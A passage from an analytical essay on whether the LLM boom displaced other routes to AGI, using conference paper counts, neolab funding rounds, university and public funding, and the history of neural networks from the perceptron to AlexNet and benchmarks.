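This is the clearest evidence that LLMs displaced other work, but it is weak evidence about AGI, because few people thought that a specialised grammar corrector would lead there. LLMs can also do most of these tasks, so some researchers presumably left because their problem was largely solved. Topics also decline for reasons unrelated to LLMs. At CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined as researchers turned to a newer technique.

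Many more topics grew but lost share. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system on a fixed record of past actions, peaked at 1.6 times its 2022 count. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell similar examples from different ones, peaked at 2.1 times. Both fell behind the conferences as a whole, which grew to 2.3 times their 2022 size by 2025. Causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, reached 2.5 times its 2022 count, so it gained share for at least a while.

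Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, found that several classical machine-learning topics declined between 2019 and 2024. This means that the topics' share of papers fell, not necessarily the number published. The researchers aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per field each year, however many the conferences published, so a topic that grew more slowly than its field would appear to shrink.

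Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and video by gradually removing noise, also increased sharply, from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. That could account for about a quarter of the growth in papers without a language-model keyword. Research outside LLMs did grow, but much of that growth had nothing to do with finding another route to AGI.

### The rival routes

Reinforcement learning is by far the largest rival to LLMs. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 138 papers across all its branches in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, and its share rose from 5.6% to 6.1%. The number of papers rose every year, without the sudden jump they saw for LLMs and diffusion models.

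But reinforcement learning is also used to train LLMs. Growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, when LLM developers were adopting it widely, and Khanbayov and Kurban think this adoption explains some of the rise. Nobody has counted how many of the 1,202 papers are about LLMs. If more than about 85 (7%) are, reinforcement learning research outside LLMs has lost share since 2017. If at least 1,065 (89%) are, the number of papers outside LLMs has fallen too. The true figure is probably in between, which would mean that this research has lost share while growing in number.

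Rankings of AI research fields depend heavily on how people label their papers. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement learning and robotics the dominant and fastest-growing field at that conference. But Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 201 papers with the keyword "Large Language Models", 174 with "Reinforcement Learning" and 137 with "LLM". Combining the two LLM keywords puts LLMs well ahead, though counting reinforcement learning and robotics as one field can put that field first.

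World models are a much smaller topic. Khanbayov and Kurban found 4 papers with that keyword in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, which is 0.2% of the total. There were 93 papers with a language-model keyword for every one on world models. State space models, which read text in order and are a rival to the transformer, went from 3 papers to 42 over the same period. Both counts are probably too low, because researchers can work on an idea under another name. For example, someone who builds a world model for a robot to plan with might call it model-based reinforcement learning.

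Both topics are growing about fourfold a year, and Khanbayov and Kurban examined whether such growth lasts. They looked for topics that were new, growing fast, present at three or more conferences and still fairly small. Of the 71 topics that met these conditions in 2022, 19 (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all the topics they followed. World models met the conditions in 2025, so if the same rate holds, they have roughly a one in four chance of at least tripling by 2028. Even 120 papers would be well under 1% of the 2025 total.

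The best figures on neurosymbolic and brain-inspired systems come from abinzzz (2026), a personal website that compiles official conference lists. Across 2025 and the first half of 2026, authors filed 1,314 accepted papers under foundation models and LLMs, 537 under reinforcement learning, and 75 under neurosymbolic and hybrid systems. The last heading also covers physics-informed networks and formal proofs, so fewer than 75 of these papers are about Goertzel's kind of system. At least 30 papers list spiking neural networks as a keyword.

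In the same lists, 96 papers under the LLM heading have "Reinforcement Learning" as a keyword, while only 12 papers under the reinforcement learning heading have "Large Language Models". These counts cover only one spelling of each term, but they suggest that people who train LLMs by reinforcement learning often submit their papers as LLM research. If so, the official headings separate LLM work from other reinforcement learning research better than keywords do.

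### Three definitions, several answers

How the alternatives have fared depends on which of the three definitions of "alternative" is used. Keywords don't show which component of a system is central, so the strict definition (no LLM at all) and the middle one (no LLM at the centre) require a guess about how many reinforcement learning papers involve LLMs. The guesses in this table are only illustrations. The baseline is the 138 reinforcement learning papers from 2017, 5.6% of the total.

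| Definition and assumption | Papers in 2025 | Share | Number compared with 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: all reinforcement learning, world models and state space models | 1,284 | 6.5% | 9.3 times |
| Middle: a quarter of reinforcement learning papers have an LLM at the centre | about 940 | 4.8% | 6.8 times |
| Strict: half of reinforcement learning papers contain an LLM | about 640 | 3.2% | 4.6 times |
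| Strict: 90% of reinforcement learning papers contain an LLM | about 160 | 0.8% | 1.2 times |

The middle and strict rows leave out state space models, since a state space model that predicts text is still an LLM. A few papers may appear under more than one topic, in which case counting each paper once would lower the totals slightly.

The number of papers on alternatives rises in every row, even with the extreme assumption in the last one. Their share rises under the loose definition and falls under the others. Alternatives have therefore kept their share only if work on LLMs' reinforcement learning counts as an alternative. Without that work, their share has fallen, perhaps by a lot.

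None of the rows is limited to work aimed at AGI. Many reinforcement learning papers, for example, are about controlling traffic lights or proving how fast an algorithm learns. If one paper in ten was aimed at AGI in both years, all the numbers would be ten times smaller but the trends would be the same. If that proportion has changed, the trends could be quite different, and keyword searches can't show whether researchers' goals have changed.

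These comparisons also begin in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning was already growing then, so part of the rise came before the LLM boom.

### Does a small share of a large field get noticed?

In Kitcher's model, a smaller share of a larger total does not harm an approach. Chu and Evans (2021) give a reason to doubt this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, its central ideas change less.

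The study used two main measures. One is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, which here shows how concentrated citations are among a few papers. The other compares the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. In large fields, the same papers tend to stay at the top.

Chu and Evans explain this by the limits of readers' attention. When thousands of papers come out, nobody can read them all, so researchers struggle to get published, read or cited unless they refer to well-known work. A paper with a new idea can't gradually gain a following, because more papers come out before many people have noticed it. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) calls the hypothesis plausible and describes readers who compare new papers with existing paradigms instead of judging them on their merits.

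If this applies to AI, the 40 papers on world models among 2025's 19,800 papers may have had less influence than 40 papers would have had among 2017's 2,445. In Kitcher's formula, each researcher's productivity, k, would fall as the field grew, so an approach could gain researchers and still progress more slowly.

Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they can't rule out the passage of time, rather than field size, as the real cause. A young field may try many ideas, settle on a good one, and then grow because of it. LLMs fit that explanation at least as well, because their success attracted people to AI.

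New topics also still seem able to grow quickly in AI research. Diffusion models went from almost nothing before 2021 to 757 papers in 2023, at conferences that were already large. This is consistent with Chu and Evans, who found that when new papers in large fields do become highly cited, they don't get there gradually. The sudden jumps that Khanbayov and Kurban describe would be expected if new ideas in a crowded field either catch on quickly or get ignored. An alternative to LLMs that produced a striking result could therefore spread within two or three years. An alternative that needed a decade of work before its first striking result would have a harder time, and some critics think AGI will need that kind of work.

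### The 2026 conferences, and work that never reaches one

The main conferences are still growing overall. abinzzz reports that ICLR went from 3,703 papers in 2025 to 5,351 in 2026, and CVPR from 2,871 to 4,068, while AAAI, a general AI conference, shrank from 3,028 to 2,375. Together, the three grew by 23%, so the number of papers outside LLMs would have fallen only if their share had dropped by nearly a fifth in a single year. The topic counts on the website combine 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether that happened.

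Newer ideas often appear first at workshops, which most paper counts leave out. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for this year's conference. One is about diffusion language models, which apply the noise-removing method to text, and another is about moving beyond predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both approaches depart from the standard recipe, so they count as alternatives under the loose definition, but they are still ways of building language models and wouldn't satisfy LeCun or Chollet.

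Counts of accepted papers also exclude rejected ones. If Chu and Evans are right that unfamiliar work struggles to get published in large fields, unusual approaches should be overrepresented among rejected papers. The counts would then understate the share of researchers working on alternatives. Comparing submissions with acceptances by topic would test this.

Secrecy probably biases the counts in the other direction. The leading companies do much of the most expensive LLM research and no longer publish most of it, so LLMs' share of papers is likely to be lower than their share of the work. A paper count also weights a student's experiment on one graphics chip the same as a training run that costs millions of dollars.

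## Where money, staff and computing power go

Chollet complained in June 2024 that LLMs were taking all the new resources, and the funding figures supported his complaint. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by Rosenberg and Kotite, reports that until early that year, venture capitalists invested less than $1 billion a quarter in AI model developers other than the frontier laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and the few others that build the most capable LLMs). Some of that money went to developers that worked on biology or audio, or built LLMs for particular customers, so other routes to AGI must have received even less.

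That changed quickly. Sutskever announced his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in the same month as Chollet's interview. By 17 June 2026, investors had put $40 billion into more than 40 "neolabs", start-ups whose founders seek a research breakthrough before a product, according to Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at the venture firm Radical Ventures. Their firm owns stakes in several neolabs and is looking for more, but their funding data come from PitchBook, a commercial database. Another venture firm, Leonis Capital, used a wider definition and counted $94.3 billion in 119 neolabs since 2024, according to the Chinese news site 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

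Neither total is a good measure of how much money has gone to alternatives to LLMs, because some neolabs train LLMs and others make robots or tools for scientists. Rosenberg and Kotite put the neolabs pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, but that figure includes teams that left frontier laboratories and may be building similar systems. The only way to find out how much has gone to alternatives is to check each company.

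### Who raised what

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Both figures appear in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), from Cathay Capital, one of AMI's lead investors, and in Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Three months later AMI had only about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It had raised about $86 million per employee, so a lack of money can't be what limits its research at the moment.

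World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion of new funding in February. Its first product generates 3D scenes from images, video or text, and the company hopes to improve storytelling, robotics and science. It doesn't mention AGI in the announcement, so it's debatable whether its work counts as another route to AGI. Odyssey, which also builds world models, raised $310 million in June (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). In the same month, Aether AI raised $20 million for models that let robots reason about cause and effect (Dina, 2026, *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*).

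Ineffable Intelligence departs furthest from LLMs. David Silver, who led the work on Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded it to build a system that learns everything from its own actions. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which co-led the company's first funding round, sum up the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The round raised $1.1 billion, according to the company's law firm, Cooley, in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026).

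Chollet's company, Ndea, works on program synthesis and is much smaller. When Chollet and Knoop launched it in January 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the company had raised any capital. Y Combinator, the start-up programme Ndea joined in winter 2026, lists a team of 15.

Brain-inspired research gets its money from a philanthropist rather than from venture capitalists. Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, co-founded the non-profit Astera Institute. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the institute's AGI work more than $1 billion over the coming decade. Astera (2025) had already promised at least $600 million over ten years for neuroscience. If a researcher costs $2 million a year in pay and computing power, $1 billion over a decade supports about 50 people. That money would probably have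 been available even without the LLM boom.

SSI, the company with the most money, is the hardest to classify. The Decoder reports that it raised $2 billion in 2025, and in July 2026 Nvidia reportedly agreed to invest another $5 billion (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). Sutskever says the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works (卜, *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*). SSI has published none of it, so outsiders can't tell whether its design centres on an LLM or uses one at all.

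Flapping Airplanes is hard to classify because sources describe its work differently. Citing Bloomberg, Rojas (2026) reports in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* that it raised $1 billion in October 2026, nine months after a first round of $180 million, and describes a plan to train large AI models on less data. Rosenberg and Kotite instead list it under energy-based models, which score whole candidate answers against a set of constraints rather than generating them piece by piece. A model trained on less data could still be an improved LLM, while an energy-based model sounds like a real alternative.

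The last three columns apply the definitions of "alternative" given earlier: strict (no LLM anywhere in the system), middle (no LLM at its centre) and loose (any serious departure from the standard recipe).

| Organisation | Amount and date | Stated approach | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | JEPA world models | yes | yes | yes |
| World Labs | $1 billion, February 2026 | World models of 3D space | probably | yes | yes |
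| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning from experience alone | yes | yes | yes |
| Odyssey | $310 million, June 2026 | World models | probably | yes | yes |
| Aether AI | $20 million, June 2026 | Causal world models for robots | probably | yes | yes |
| Ndea | undisclosed at its launch, January 2025 | Program synthesis guided by deep learning | only if the guide isn't an LLM | yes | yes |
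| Astera Institute | over $1 billion across ten years, February 2026 | Brain-inspired designs | probably | yes | yes |
| SSI | $2 billion, 2025; $5 billion, July 2026 | Neglected aspects of the brain | unknown | unknown | probably |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, January 2026; $1 billion, October 2026 | Learning from less data | unclear | unclear | probably |

The first five companies in the table raised a total of $3.46 billion, all from February to June 2026. SSI and Flapping Airplanes, which might or might not be working on an alternative to LLMs, raised $8.18 billion together, about 70% of the table's venture money.

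Even without those two, the amount has clearly grown. In the first quarter of 2026, AMI and World Labs alone raised $2.03 billion, more than twice what all model developers outside the frontier laboratories used to raise in a quarter. AMI, World Labs and Ineffable together raised $3.13 billion in about ten weeks. By Rosenberg and Kotite's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. Investors would hardly have invested so much in unproven research if they hadn't seen from LLMs how profitable a breakthrough in AI could be. The boom has therefore probably increased the absolute amount of venture capital that goes to alternatives.

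### Next to the data centres

These sums are still tiny compared with what the companies that own the data centres spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. AMI's $1.03 billion is 0.14% of that.

The comparison is misleading, though, because most of the $740 billion will pay for buildings and machines that run search engines, advertising, chatbots and other firms' software for customers. Very little of it is a bet on how to reach AGI. Researchers working on other routes will also use some of the machines, because cloud companies rent them to anyone who can pay.

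A fairer comparison is how much investors have put into each kind of laboratory. The frontier laboratories have raised nearly $400 billion, and the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, or 3.6% of the combined total. Including the rounds that SSI and Flapping Airplanes raised after mid-June, the neolabs have raised $21 billion, or 5%. This comparison also understates the neolabs' share of research funding, because frontier laboratories spend some of their money on serving customers. But it overstates the share going to alternatives to LLMs, because some neolabs train LLMs too.

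### Universities and public money

Industry's dominance of AI research predates ChatGPT. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented it in *Science* in 2023, and *Study*, Eastwood's account for the MIT Sloan School, gives their main figures. About 70% of people with AI doctorates went into industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built 96% of the year's largest AI models, and industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those of universities. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

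The number of research faculty at universities had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while hiring in industry had risen eightfold. If universities and companies had started out level, the universities' share would have fallen from 50% to 11% even with no drop in faculty numbers.

None of this directly measures the balance between LLMs and other approaches, since companies also employ people who work on alternatives. But universities are where researchers can most easily spend ten years on an idea that doesn't sell. Industry also produced 91% of the leading benchmarks, and Ahmed worried that universities would lose their independence because young researchers who want to do well on those benchmarks will tend to work on what industry works on. That is plausible, but Ahmed did not present it as a finding.

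Governments could fill the gap, but their budgets are small compared with the venture rounds. In 2021, US agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research of all kinds. AMI raised more than two thirds of that amount in a single round. In 2023, the US government announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes, or $20 million each, the same amount Aether raised as a start-up.

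Some public programmes support methods outside the LLM mainstream. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds work combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £42 million programme to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper, partly by borrowing principles from nature. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which cost about €600 million over the decade to 2023, studied the brain and built computers inspired by it. But DARPA wants dependable military systems, the British agency wants cheap computing and the European project mostly aimed to understand the brain, so hardly any of this money was for reaching AGI by another route. France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, may have given the most direct public support in Europe by investing in AMI's funding round. Temasek, owned by the government of Singapore, also took part.

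### What the boom takes from the alternatives

Higher pay is the most obvious way that LLM work could draw researchers away from other approaches. Rosenberg and Kotite describe a worst case in which a neolab's staff leave for established companies that offer ten times as much, but they don't say how often this happens. A start-up that matched such offers could afford only a tenth as many people, and a university couldn't match them at all.

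Some researchers do leave the frontier laboratories to start neolabs. More than 40 neolab founders came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories combined. The founders of Emulate, for example, worked on DeepMind's Genie world models, and in September they were in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). But such moves add less to work on alternatives than the sums suggest, because when someone leaves a world-model team at Google to start a world-model company, Google's loss offsets part of the new company's gain.

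Computing power may now be a tighter limit than money. Rosenberg and Kotite say it usually accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, and that the real constraint is securing a guaranteed supply for several years. LLM companies want the same chips, which presumably raises the price.

Higher computing prices hurt research groups less if their funding has also grown. If a group spends 60% of its budget on computing power and LLM demand doubles the price, the same work costs 1.6 times as much. A start-up whose funding has also doubled can still do 25% more work than before, but a university group with a fixed grant can do 37.5% less. The LLM boom could therefore increase research on alternatives at companies with famous founders while reducing it in universities, and a total for the whole field would not show the reduction. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

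Fame seems to matter a great deal to investors. 新浪科技 reports that Leonis Capital found valuing a neolab is often like auctioning researchers who have left big companies. LeCun raised about 50 times as much for world models as Biwei Huang, the less famous academic who founded Aether, though Aether's narrower plans may explain part of the difference. If investors mostly pay for reputations, they will back the approaches that well-known people favour, and an unknown researcher with a better idea could go unfunded.

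### What the boom gives back

Chipmakers have invested some of their profits from LLMs in the alternatives. Nvidia has invested in AMI, World Labs, SSI and Flapping Airplanes, and Rosenberg and Kotite found that it invests in AI model developers more often than any venture capital firm does. Nvidia and Ineffable are also designing computing systems for reinforcement learning, NVIDIA announced. SSI, which used to rely mainly on Google's chips, expects Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Google, which develops LLMs, also invested in SSI, even though SSI is a possible rival.

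Another chipmaker, AMD, agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is nearly seven times what World Labs had raised, which was a $1 billion round and about $230 million before it, according to *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A sale at that price should encourage investment in other world-model companies. It may also change what World Labs works on, because AMD wants help designing chips for robots and self-driving cars.

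Chipmakers that fund AI research gain when a new laboratory buys a lot of their chips. They therefore have good reason to support world models and reinforcement learning, which run well on those chips, and much less reason to support spiking neural networks, which don't. If chipmakers' money replaces other funding, it could strengthen the hardware lottery that Hooker described, even as it weakens the dominance of LLMs.

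The boom has also made some kinds of research more valuable. Rojas reports that Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, and told Bloomberg that getting even 10% more out of each chip would be worth a great deal. If half of the $740 billion goes to chips, 10% of that is $37 billion a year. Learning from less data was an interesting scientific problem before ChatGPT, but nobody could have valued a solution that highly then.

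Shared software helps every approach. Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building neural networks, and made them free. Both are older than ChatGPT, so they are a benefit of deep learning in general more than of LLMs. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told O'Brien that some of the advances behind chatbots can also help build a robot's brain. LLMs that write code are probably the biggest such benefit now, and they work as well for building a logic engine as for training another chatbot. There don't seem to be good measurements of how much they speed up work on the alternatives.

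Funding that arrives during a boom can disappear when the boom ends. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026. One large deal survived. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, planned in September to raise $1 billion for a start-up called Discovery Loop, according to 新浪科技. In early December the company announced $1.2 billion in funding, according to Financial Times reports listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. But Discovery Loop aims to speed up science with AI and hasn't presented itself as an alternative to LLMs. Its investors may also have agreed to the terms before the worst of the falls. World Labs' owners are more exposed to a fall in chip shares, because AMD is paying them in its own stock.

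### Inside the large laboratories

The frontier laboratories may do more research on alternatives than all the start-ups together, though the start-ups are easier to see. Google DeepMind built Genie, and Dileep George worked there on agents with memory and planning before leaving to lead Astera's AGI research. Outsiders can't tell how many people at DeepMind still do such work, and it has become harder to find out.

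OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made its staff wait six months before publishing strategically important papers on generative AI. These examples support Chollet's complaint that laboratories have stopped sharing their best work, though two cases can't show how much less they publish. Companies that don't build LLMs can be secretive too. According to The Decoder, even SSI's investors have seen little of its research.

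Secrecy matters because the largest case of crowding out could be inside Google. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019. DeepMind was then famous for programs that learned to play Go and StarCraft, so a large part of its research would now count as an alternative to LLMs. If AMI, World Labs and Ineffable spread their $3.13 billion over three years, together they will spend about $1.04 billion a year, less than Google spent on DeepMind in 2019.

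Suppose that DeepMind spent its entire 2019 budget on alternatives. If Google has since moved more than about 70% of that amount to LLMs, the three start-ups haven't made up for the loss. If Google has kept funding the older work from a much bigger budget, the start-ups' spending is all additional. Google doesn't publish the figures needed to tell which is true. Counting SSI would add another $2.3 billion a year on the same assumption, more than DeepMind's entire 2019 budget, but SSI only counts if Sutskever's secret project is not an LLM.

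## How neural networks survived when other approaches dominated

The history of neural networks is long enough to show whether a neglected approach can recover, unlike the funding and publication records since ChatGPT, which cover only a few years. LLMs are neural networks, and for most of the half-century before 2012 the leading figures in AI preferred other methods.

### The perceptron and its rivals

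In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the work. Bernard Widrow at Stanford and a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute built similar machines.

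Neural network researchers had rivals in symbolic AI, in which a program reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols. The symbolic researchers had a much richer patron, the defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of it for Marvin Minsky's work. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that an ONR grant at the time was worth $40,000 or $50,000. Rosenblatt may have had several grants at once, since a Cornell colleague remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

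ARPA also took advice from the people it funded. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading symbolic researcher, recalled that 20 or 30 of them would meet for a few days to talk science and help the agency plan its next projects.

### Did one book end the research?

In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could and couldn't do. In the usual account, it proved that neural networks were a dead end, and research stopped for more than a decade. Minsky gave that account himself in 1981, saying there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons but "our book put a stop to those".

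The book's proofs covered only perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. The best-known example is a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, that should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The unit answers yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections, and t is a threshold. To answer yes to either input alone, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. To answer no when both inputs are 0, t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than t as well, so the unit wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

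An extra layer of neurons removes the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train it. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that networks with more layers would be sterile. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of such networks was still mostly unexplored.

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the damage came before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Widrow had already moved on to antennas and telephone systems. The Stanford Research Institute group ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to robotics based on symbolic AI. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Rosenblatt was still working on a large perceptron when he died in a boating accident in 1971. Like the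 study that supposedly ended research on bacteria and ulcers, the book appeared when the approach was already in decline. But many of its arguments were well known by the mid-1960s, so they may have done some of the damage before it was published.

In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that *Perceptrons* came to be read as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. By 1976, a few years after neural networks, its main rival, had lost their funding, two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were citing "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for the symbolic approach.

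Olazaran assumed from the start that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific controversy ends, so he was always likely to find social causes. There was also a real technical problem. Researchers had no way to train several layers, and many would probably have left whatever ARPA did. Still, the evidence of crowding out is better for this period than for anything since 2022. Minsky and Papert said they wrote the book partly because "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on networks. Denicoff said that research money seldom grows and mostly gets redistributed, so each exciting new field displaces something else.

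### The people who carried on

Olazaran names twelve researchers who worked on neural networks or related topics in the 1970s: five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan. The list isn't complete, but the group was clearly small. Most of them had moved closer to neurobiology or psychology, so much of their funding presumably came from those fields. A count of AI papers in 1975 would therefore have missed much of the work on neural networks, which later became the dominant approach. Counts of papers at today's AI conferences could likewise miss research on other routes to AGI if it is done in other fields.

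Two of the twelve, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, held a small meeting in California in 1979 because they thought people were doing the same work without knowing it. A research group formed in San Diego in 1981, including David Rumelhart and other psychologists who had worked within the symbolic approach and grown dissatisfied with it. They were established scientists, who can perhaps change direction more safely. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites evidence that frequent changes of topic make researchers less productive early in their careers and more productive later.

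In 1986 the San Diego group published backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed to the error, then adjusts each connection slightly. Koch and Peterson call this a rediscovery, because others had found the method before.

One early demonstration was NETtalk, by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It trained on 1,024 words for about 12 hours on a minicomputer and reached 95% accuracy. On new text from the same speaker it scored 78%. The best commercial system, which used hand-written rules, was still better, but many people believed that it had taken 15 years to develop, and NETtalk had taken a summer. (The commercial system's designer later said that the comparable part had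 taken three years.)

Olazaran reports that Rappa and Debackere, in *The emergence of a new technology* (1989), estimated that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Of the 700 they later surveyed, three quarters had entered the field since 1984, and about 70% came from electrical engineering, physical science or computer science. At a 1986 meeting, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from the 1960s, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself.

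The San Diego group did its early work while symbolic AI was booming. The boom's commercial product was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from facts and if-then rules that specialists supply by hand. The market for expert systems collapsed only in the late 1980s, when many start-ups closed. So this small group made the decisive progress before the dominant approach stalled, and the stall may have helped it recruit. That is encouraging for people working on alternatives to LLMs now, although the San Diego group needed very little computing power.

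The symbolic and neural network camps seem to have kept largely separate literatures. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) maps the 100 authors cited most in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking those who are often cited together. A community-detection algorithm split the map into two tight clusters. The paper describes a long struggle in which the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" work on neural networks.

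They also traced the two camps' influence over time by comparing citations to 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods. This comparison is less useful for the 1990s and 2000s, because by then the strongest rivals to neural networks were statistical methods, which neither set of search terms covers.

### The second loss of favour

In the mid-1990s many researchers moved to support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. These came with mathematical guarantees, whereas training a neural network took a lot of trial and error and might never reach the best solution. Training was also slow on ordinary processors, and custom parallel chips cost too much. By the early 2000s, Koch and Peterson write, neural networks had fallen out of favour.

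This second decline was much milder than the first. The International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members by 1989, and even if most of them had left, the rest would still have far outnumbered the dozen or so researchers of the 1970s. Companies also stayed interested. Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten postcodes, LeNet, came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

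The best-known patron of these years was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Hinton moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship that let him do research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute to launch a programme on neural computation in 2004. LeCun joined too. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) credits the programme with bringing together Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later won the award.

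CIFAR has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Hinton had a university post regardless of the programme, and nobody can say whether the three would have given up without it. The programme probably helped them by putting scattered people in regular contact, as the 1979 meeting had done for an earlier group.

Neural networks got their chance with ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs that researchers used for an annual competition. In 2012 Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. From 2013, the number of papers on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, rose sharply.

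### One standard of success

Koch and Peterson attribute much of this takeover to benchmarks, tests on which researchers compare their systems' scores. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, had little money for speech recognition and wanted to know what it was buying. He proposed a competition to transcribe recordings that the entrants hadn't heard. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

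In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical method from the 1960s that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. The next year it won easily. Competitions then spread to other fields, and eventually a paper needed a leading score to get into the main machine-learning conferences.

Benchmarks twice rescued an unfashionable approach, first the statistical method and then, in 2012, neural networks. Opponents had raised theoretical objections for decades, but they could hardly dispute the scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking.

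Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks made the field productive, but think they then locked it in. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. Other strengths, such as learning from little data, stop counting. Machine-learning papers used to reward that strength by including graphs of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, but tables of final scores have largely replaced them. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the reliance on scores and the rise of large networks reinforced each other, because large networks are so hard to understand that reviewers have little else to judge.

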